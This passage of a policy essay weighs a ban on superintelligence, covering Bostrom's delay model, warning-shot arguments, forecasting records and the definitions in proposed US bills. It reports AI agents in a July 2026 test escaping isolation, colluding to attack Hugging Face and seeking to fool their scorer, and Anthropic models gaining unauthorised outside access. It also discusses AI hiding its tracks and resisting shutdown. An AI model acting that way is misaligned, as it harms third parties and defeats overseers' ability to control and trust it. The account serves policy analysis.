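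His simplest model includes only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%. In the terms of the worked example, the average person loses 40 years in a catastrophe and gains 1,360 from a success, so L is about 0.03. Most supporters of a ban would put L far higher.

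Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety improves. One person in forty dies each year in his model, so a four-year moratorium shuts out about 10% of those who would have benefited, which is close to the cost of 0.1 assumed above. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about five weeks for a starting risk of 10%, about three years for 20%, and about seven years for 50%.

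In a later version of the model, the timing of the pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself. He would therefore move quickly until that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. On this view, a ban imposed before anyone can build such a system would improve safety less per year of delay than a short pause just afterwards.

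The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Because the paper's model adds up expected years of life, a 97% chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people for the benefit of the rest. Few people would accept the second, which suggests that people do not judge such choices by average lifespan alone.

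Bostrom acknowledges that the model also leaves out future generations. If their lives count too, a delay of ten or even a hundred years is trivial compared with the centuries that might follow, and the loss from the moratorium in the worked example falls from 0.1 to almost nothing. Any pause that reduces the risk is then better than going ahead. But counting future people does not clearly favour a permanent ban, since they would also lose whatever superintelligence could have given them. Bostrom draws no firm policy conclusion from his models and says a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

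### From Joy's essay to the 2025 statement

In 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started a public argument about giving up whole technologies. Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted by the farm-policy institute IATP). He cited the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and thought that verifying such a policy would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

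Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought narrow limits could work, but giving up entire fields could not. His reply is partly a forecast. If a technology is inevitable, banning it would only do harm, and a sensible government would work on making it safer instead. If governments can stop it, calling it inevitable may discourage them from trying.

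In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to go six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This was a much smaller request than relinquishment. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Roussel and colleagues, but Druzin and colleagues note that "there was no pause". A fixed period is simple because nobody has to judge when it is over, but it is also arbitrary, since six months may pass without any progress on safety.

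Aguirre's essay of February 2024 went much further. He proposed indefinite limits on how much computation is used to train any single AI system and on how fast it runs, and wrote of building superhuman general-purpose AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever." The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 falls between his essay and the 2023 letter. It replaces the letter's fixed period with two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, which put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, as the Wingspread version of precaution does.

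Supporters of the proposed prohibition disagree about whether it is a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions are defensible. The policy would act as a ban for now because nobody can meet its conditions, but it would stop being one if somebody solved the safety problem and persuaded the public.

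This ambiguity probably helped attract signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000, from religious leaders, Nobel laureates and political figures on both left and right. A person who never wants superintelligence can sign the same sentence as a person who wants it in ten years with proper safeguards. They might disagree once a legislature had to specify who decides whether the conditions have been met.

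### The range of positions

Hardly anyone asks for a ban that could never end. A later Congress could repeal even the permanent prohibition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a worldwide ban with no end date, but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. People who want the longest bans think superintelligence is unlikely to be controllable soon, if ever, and many share Aguirre's view that weaker AI can supply most of the benefits.

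Supporters of a conditional ban have more hope for safety research. They want the benefits of superintelligence too, and think it is worth waiting a few years or decades for a much better chance of getting them. The 2025 statement and the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues are examples of this position.

Under licensing, officials judge each system individually, so they can approve a safe one without lifting a general prohibition. Bostrom thinks such rules might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the safety criteria precisely enough. His model of safety testing illustrates the problem. In it, a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would therefore pass a single test 80% of the time, and five independent tests in a row about a third of the time. If real tests are that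 weak, even a well-meaning regulator will license dangerous systems. This is perhaps the best argument for prohibiting instead of regulating, though it weakens as tests improve.

Liability leaves companies free to build but makes them pay for the damage they cause. Officials don't have to foresee every danger, because companies that face enormous claims have reason to look for risks themselves. Liability works well when there is an injured party, a court and a defendant with enough money. None of these would exist after human extinction. Even in a smaller disaster, a company worth $1 trillion could not pay for $50 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid that disaster than to avoid one that would just bankrupt it.

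Those who prefer light rules think AI's benefits are large and the case for catastrophe is weak, or that existing law can deal with most harms as they appear. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has criticised precautionary AI policy for sacrificing medical and economic benefits to speculative fears. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, objected to the 2025 statement on the grounds that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel and colleagues. The objection about China assumes that other countries would not stop, and it would be much weaker if China had agreed to the same terms.

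A single law can combine several of these approaches. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to risk and bans systems whose risk it classes as "unacceptable". Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not directly address the possibility of extinction.

### Whether regulation makes a ban less likely

Regulating advanced AI may weaken demand for a ban, because worried voters can see that somebody is in charge. Good rules might also prevent small accidents that would have alarmed the public. Licensed companies acquire customers, employees and investors who would lose from a ban. Bad rules could weaken public demand for a ban about as much without removing the danger. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", meaning regulation that adds cost and paperwork but does nothing about the real risks.

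Regulation can also make a later ban easier. An agency that licenses large training runs has to define which systems it covers, hire people who can assess them and find out where the big computing centres are. If a frightening incident then turned the public against advanced AI, the legislature could order the agency to stop issuing licences, which would be much faster than creating an inspectorate. The agency might even stop large training runs without new legislation, by demanding evidence of safety that no company could provide. In some countries, slow and expensive approval has brought nuclear power close to this kind of de facto ban.

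Bostrom also suggests how a temporary pause might become what he calls a "permaban". He compares officials to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Each time the date for resuming development arrives, they think "not today" and set a later one. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about it happening under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

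There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. The EU's law shows that legislators can include bans in a regulatory system, but the uses it forbids are much narrower than the creation of a powerful general system. In the United States, blocking regulation may have strengthened the demand for a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and by September 2026 members of Congress were proposing to outlaw superintelligence. Some people who would once have accepted safety rules may have concluded that only a ban would be enough. But AI also became far more capable over those two years, which could explain the change just as well.

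A regulator's powers probably matter more than its existence. An office that only collects safety reports could reassure the public without being able to stop anything. An agency that can refuse licences and shut down computing centres could enforce a ban within days of the decision.

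## Whether the danger would be recognised in time

Even if an agency could halt AI development within days, someone with authority would have to believe, while a halt was still possible, that the danger was real.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to control a technology before it does harm, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have banned cars with opposition from only a few wealthy owners, but it had no evidence about smog or motorway deaths. By 1960 it had plenty of evidence, but a ban would have been much harder because many of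 its voters drove to work.

AI is well past the stage when it would be easy to ban. More than a billion people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

A ban on superintelligence would be easier than a ban on AI in one respect, because nobody uses superintelligence yet and people could keep their chatbots. But the same companies and engineers work on both, using the same chips, and investors have paid for data centres because they expect models to keep improving. A halt in 2015 would have inconvenienced far fewer people, but it would have been very hard to justify, since the systems of the time were mostly good at narrow tasks such as labelling photographs.

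Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies that they can easily correct when they discover mistakes. He did not think that better prediction would solve the problem. His advice is sensible for power stations, but a superintelligence might resist correction.

### The warning-shot argument

A warning shot from a weaker AI system could supply the missing knowledge while people could still act on it. For it to lead to a ban in time, five things have to be true:

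1. An accident that people can survive happens before the catastrophe.
2. People see the accident for what it is.
3. They blame the technology and not just one careless firm.
4. Their response is large enough.
5. The response comes before the next, more dangerous system.

There is fairly good reason to expect an accident first, because companies build AI in a series of versions, and a clumsy system with harmful aims will probably appear before a competent one. But a system capable of seizing control would do better to behave well until nobody could stop it, so visible accidents might become rarer just as the danger became serious.

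*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers several kinds of disaster and concludes that an effective warning may never come. One is a pandemic that somebody creates with AI's help. It would be sudden and terrible, but governments would be busy with the sick while AI development continued at much the same speed. People might also never learn that AI had played a part. Scientists have still not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen need not carry any sign that its maker consulted an AI. The company whose model helped might have no record of the conversation, or might prefer to hide it.

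Even when the facts are public, people need some idea of what they mean. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, written by a supporter of strong AI safety measures, argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand its significance. People who have never thought about machines escaping control may mistake an escape for an ordinary computer fault rather than see it as evidence of a larger danger. If so, years of unsuccessful campaigning could still help by teaching people how to interpret a later accident.

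People can also blame an AI incident on different causes. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real risk was always the wrong people using AI, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. The LessWrong essay predicts a similar response to a cyberattack, since the skills that let AI break into a network also help defenders protect it. If armed robots put down a riot, people might blame the police and the manufacturer and hardly think about the companies developing the AI.

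How strongly people respond to an event depends on more than how much harm it does. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, by the essay's figures, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. People seem to react most strongly when an event disrupts their own lives.

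Some people would barely change their minds about AI risk even after a disaster. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an older online discussion, cites a study in which people sceptical about AI risk would raise their estimate of it only from 0.10% to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. One possible explanation, which would support the warning-shot argument, is that they expected the public to react strongly enough to end the danger. The discussion rejects this explanation, citing weak preparations for the next pandemic.

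Finally, the response has to be quick. If a major law takes eighteen months to pass and developers produce a stronger system every six months, there will be three more generations of AI by the time the law passes.

### The attack of July 2026 and the response

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that it had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found unapproved ways to communicate, and about 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These numbers come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a research group. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the attackers were looking for information about the test's automated scorer, to find better ways to fool it.

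The damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and that Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. The incident therefore met the first condition of the warning-shot argument, that a survivable and instructive accident occur.

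OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. OpenAI published a longer report on 26 August, and the independent investigation came out the same week.

On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the July attack at length. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk also surged that month, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. It is hard to tell how much of the surge came from the attack and how much from the resignation.

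California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. He sued on 16 November. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

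People were slow to see what had happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office. Anthropic took longer to find one of its own cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company reported that its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed an incident from January, which it found only in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Even Cotra, who studies these risks professionally, began the investigation thinking that a few agents had escaped separately. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. Each could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

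The bill and the lawsuit assign blame differently. Sanders's office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of AI escaping control and hacking other companies, which suggests the technology is at fault. California called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it strengthens the case for restricting the whole industry.

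Anthropic at first gave Congress a more reassuring explanation, writing that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), noted that the company later walked the letter back. The testing environment was indeed misconfigured, since Anthropic's models had internet access after being told they had none. Such a mistake calls for more careful testing, but careful testing may not be enough if agents deliberately get round their restrictions.

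So far the response has been substantial but well short of a ban. It includes a bill, a lawsuit, detailed public reports, and promises from OpenAI of stricter isolation and more monitoring. The lawsuit seeks court orders against the alleged unlawful practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Counting each of the 700 attacking agents would give $1.75 million per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, but counting each customer would give $2.5 billion if a million were misled. None of these remedies is a general ban on building more powerful models. Congress has not passed the bill, and the delays in development so far were the companies' own choice.

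OpenAI released its new model, Astra, on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, 44 days after disclosing the attack. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

The bill came quickly by the standards of legislation, but Sanders had already been asking for a pause, so the attack may have given supporters of a ban better evidence without creating many new supporters. Cotra regards the attack as a major warning shot and doubts that another as clear will come in time, because future agents could hide their tracks better and companies could play down what they find. It felt to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an informed impression, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, another jump of the same size would leave very little time to pass a law.

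### Whether people get used to each step

Critics of the warning-shot argument often think that people will adapt to each new incident and never become alarmed. The LessWrong essay calls this "frog boiling" and gives the example of armed robots. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and 2024, causing some regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines. Such an assault would once have seemed like something from a film, but is now treated as defence-industry news.

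Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) argues that experts have issued so many alarms about so many technologies since 1945 that people risk becoming numb to them. A reader commenting on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators nearly always find earlier warnings that the people involved had reasons to ignore and that nothing terrible immediately followed.

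Habituation greatly reduces the chance that a series of incidents will provoke an adequate response. Suppose five incidents occur, each with a 20% chance of provoking one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. If people get used to the incidents, so that each has half the previous one's chance, the total falls to about 34%, and further incidents would never raise it above 35%. These figures assume incidents of similar size. If each does more harm than the last, alarm could grow instead.

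*Warning shots*, which defends a more hopeful theory, argues that leaders may not need a disaster to recognise the danger. With most technologies, politicians could wait for accidents because their own lives were not at stake, but AI could kill them along with everyone else. If they understood this, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose danger governments seem to have grasped quickly.

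Recognising a danger can also lead a government to build the technology instead of banning it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt took the warning seriously, and the United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Technology and Society calls the letter "the mother of all warnings about an emerging technology" and notes that Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

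### How well people have seen AI coming

Without an accident, governments have to rely on forecasts and safety assessments. In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that most groups had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that the developments these leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

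| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

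The longer record of AI forecasts is more mixed. In a 2016 review of past AI predictions, Muehlhauser considered the opposite complaint, that the field had repeatedly promised too much. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, found that most experts were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that an earlier survey of 352 researchers had got the overall pace "just right". Forecasts for 2025 were also mostly good, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was a test of hacking skills, the ability that caused the trouble in July, on which models scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

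Forecasters were right to expect that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, but the systems have improved much faster than most experts thought they would. This may make the danger harder to recognise, because people who judge AI by its effect on daily life have seen roughly what they expected.

Safety assessments are meant to catch dangers that ordinary experience misses, but they can miss some too. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

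A clean assessment is weak evidence that a model is safe if the assessment often misses dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6% if the assessment catches 95% of dangerous models, but only to about 5% if it catches half.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added in November that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR had seen extensive private data by then, but legislators could not check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the majority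 of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

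## What a ban would have to define

A legislature that accepts the danger must still define what it forbids in terms a judge can apply, and the minds it most wants to forbid do not exist yet. Asbestos, by contrast, was a known mineral when countries banned it. The Erewhonians in Samuel Butler's novel avoided the problem by banning everything invented in the previous 271 years, but a country that did the same today would lose every invention since 1755.

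### Four places to draw the line

Proposals to ban advanced AI draw the line by ability, trait, input or purpose. Lawmakers who wanted to stop dangerously fast driving could likewise ban cars able to exceed 250 km/h (ability), cars with a dangerous feature such as weak brakes (trait), engines above a certain size (input), or racing on public roads (purpose).

An ability line forbids systems that match or exceed people. It describes what worries the public, and engineers can't escape it with a cleverer design because it applies regardless of how a system works. But developers can't properly test what a model can do until they have built it, so a company might spend three months training a model before discovering that it has committed a crime. A company could also avoid finding out by testing carelessly.

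A trait line forbids specific dangerous capacities, such as resisting shutdown, breaking into computers or automating AI research. Testers can look for each one separately, and some appear in systems that are still fairly weak, which gives an earlier warning. But many of these capacities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them could also help a thief. Lawmakers who want to allow the useful version have to add words of degree such as "greatly", and companies will then argue about what those words mean.

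An input line limits something AI needs, such as compute, chips or electricity. Developers know before they start whether a training run is legal, and inspectors can count chips without understanding the model. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, sets the line at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Congress Docket. It requires developers of systems above the line to take part in a federal testing programme, but doesn't ban the systems. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

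Computation is only a rough guide to ability, though. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> in three years. A fixed limit would then permit more and more capable systems. S. 2938 allows for this by letting an approved rule change the figure.

A purpose line forbids building or using AI for a particular end but allows it for others. ControlAI's proposal in Britain to ban *deliberate* superintelligence development is partly a purpose line. But people can lie about their purposes, and a company could develop superintelligence unintentionally by continuing to improve a programming assistant.

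### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate) combines ability, traits and an input in its definitions. It permanently bans superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

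Three weeks earlier, on 3 September, Sanders and Casar had published a summary with a test that was easier to meet than beating people in most domains. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, and any that somebody could easily modify to do so. That wording might have outlawed a product already on sale if OpenAI's Astra counted as AGI, as the company's president had suggested it might.

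It is still unclear which people a system must outperform to count as a superintelligence. If a court tested a model on 100 mental tasks, the model might do better than the average adult on 80 but better than the best specialist on only 20. The court would then consider it a superintelligence compared with average adults, but an ordinary product compared with specialists. The choice of tasks matters too, because a list that included thirty branches of mathematics would make a machine that is good at mathematics look more capable overall than it is.

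A definition based on the ability to disempower humanity avoids these comparisons and is based directly on the harm. But nobody could fully test whether a system met it, because a complete test would require letting the system disempower humanity. Prosecutors would have to rely on partial tests and expert opinion. Whether a system met the definition would also depend on what it could access, because the same software might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous when connected to banks, laboratories and power stations.

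The bill therefore also forbids what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes hacking. It also includes the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

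Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. If internal use were exempt, a laboratory could keep its most dangerous model off the market and use it to design the next one. S. 2938, by comparison, restricts deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which might not cover a model used only inside the company.

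The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would fall below it. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is odd because an administration could prolong the pause just by leaving posts empty.

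Afterwards, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before any public release. The rule on precursor traits applies to every person, so chartered companies would presumably have to build their models without those traits. According to the sponsors' September summary, the department would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Some capabilities would be difficult to remove. For example, a model that is good at programming will probably also be good at speeding up AI research, which consists largely of writing and running software.

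Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Covering recklessness makes sense because developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and they could otherwise always claim that its abilities surprised them. But every leading developer knows that its next model may be better at hacking than its last, so prosecutors might call almost any large training run reckless.

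### Whether it would outlaw AI already in use

Schlangen argues that existing AI has the forbidden traits. He cites the bill's sponsors, who said when they introduced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. If the sponsors are right, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. A hobbyist with a capable model on a home computer might be breaking it too, because the bill forbids possession. Schlangen also objects to punishing people for what a system could do when it has done no harm.

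Other traits would cover even more systems if read literally. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and a spam filter that learns from each day's mail arguably modifies its own functions. Judges would probably read the words more narrowly, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that when employees could face 20 years in prison.

A ban meant to work early has to cover systems that exist before the danger does. If the law applied only to finished superintelligence, nobody could break it until it was too late for the law to help. Governments already treat some other dangers this way. For example, nobody expects the police to wait for an explosion before arresting a private citizen who has a stock of plutonium. Some precursors to superintelligence already exist, which makes the law more urgent but also means it is bound to cover something people use, and its supporters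 want it to be that strict.

This is a good answer to the complaint about punishing capacity, but it doesn't excuse the wording. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but "could lead to" has no obvious limit and might cover a better memory or a faster chip. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the sponsors' reassurances. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Both may be true of small or specialised systems, but the AI models many people use every day can write programs and may well have a forbidden trait.

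Congress could exempt models released before a certain date, so that people could keep what they have. Whether that would be safe depends on how much more an old model could do with new tools.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

In November Casar proposed a narrower restriction, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X and said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress. The restriction would be a moratorium, lasting until there was better control of the situation. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the Act, without a definition.

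Lawmakers would have good reason to single out the automation of AI research. Only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI today, but GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. If a law could prevent this, it might delay superintelligence for a long time without restricting chatbots or medical software.

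It is hard to define the point at which ordinary help from AI becomes the kind a ban would forbid. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the British government's AI Security Institute distinguishes two things that a ban could easily confuse. Recursive self-improvement is the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. AI R&D automation is the growing delegation of research tasks to AI. This is already happening, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

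A ban on fully automated AI research would not affect present practice, and a company could comply by paying one employee to approve whatever the machines proposed. A ban on delegating any research to AI would have disrupted the industry even before Congress saw the bill. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that by January 2026 leading companies had started using their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation of AI helped to build the next.

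Lawmakers could try to draw the line in between, at a certain share of the work. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If Congress set the limit at 50%, Anthropic would reach it in about five months at the same linear rate of growth, or in about one month if the share kept growing 26-fold every five months. Congress would have little time to correct a badly set limit. It would also have to rely on the company's own count and its definition of high-level supervision.

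The Act's wording points to the pace of progress instead. METR's estimate of 5 November shows how hard "greatly accelerate" would be to apply. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

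At the low end of that range, if AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, it has made progress about 15% faster. At the high end, if AI accounts for all of the extra speed, it has made progress three times as fast. METR's findings are compatible with both figures, though most people would call a 15% gain modest and a tripling great. Schlangen thinks the argument over "greatly" may not matter much, because the bill also covers the capacity to "automate" research and doesn't qualify that word.

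A numerical threshold would be clearer than a word like "dramatically", and Anthropic's safety policy has one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than extra chips. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days later, in an amended securities filing, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

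Cotra and Anthropic thus disagreed about the present facts even when they had a definition. A company can reasonably take precautions because of what it expects to happen, but a prosecutor would find it much harder to convict anyone based on a forecast.

Acceleration also depends on who is using the model. The same model might double the pace of research at a laboratory with 100,000 chips but not speed up the work of a student who has none. The bill's word "capacity" seems to cover both the laboratory's copy and the student's, which makes the law harder to evade but also makes the student an offender.

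### A ban on building data centres

In March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced a bill that avoids defining intelligence. The bill, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would pause the construction of AI data centres, where companies train and run their models. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors said the moratorium would allow time to create strong federal safeguards.

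The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site where the owner develops or runs AI models "at scale", but does not define that phrase. It also covers any site, whatever its use, that has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling equipment for its hardware. Twenty megawatts would supply about 1,000 racks drawing 20 kilowatts each.

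An inspector could check most of this definition from the electrical plans and the plumbing. Because the test is so simple, it would also cover buildings that aren't used for AI. A large, liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, for example, would count as an AI data centre even if it had never run an AI model.

Companies might respond by spreading the work over several smaller sites. The drafters anticipated this and counted "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control as one. But the bill leaves it unclear whether five 15-megawatt buildings in different towns would count as connected if only data cables linked them.

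The larger gap is that the bill bans building and upgrading data centres but lets existing ones keep running. Companies could still train models there, and better methods could make those models more capable. The moratorium would therefore slow growth in computing power without setting a limit on what AI can do.

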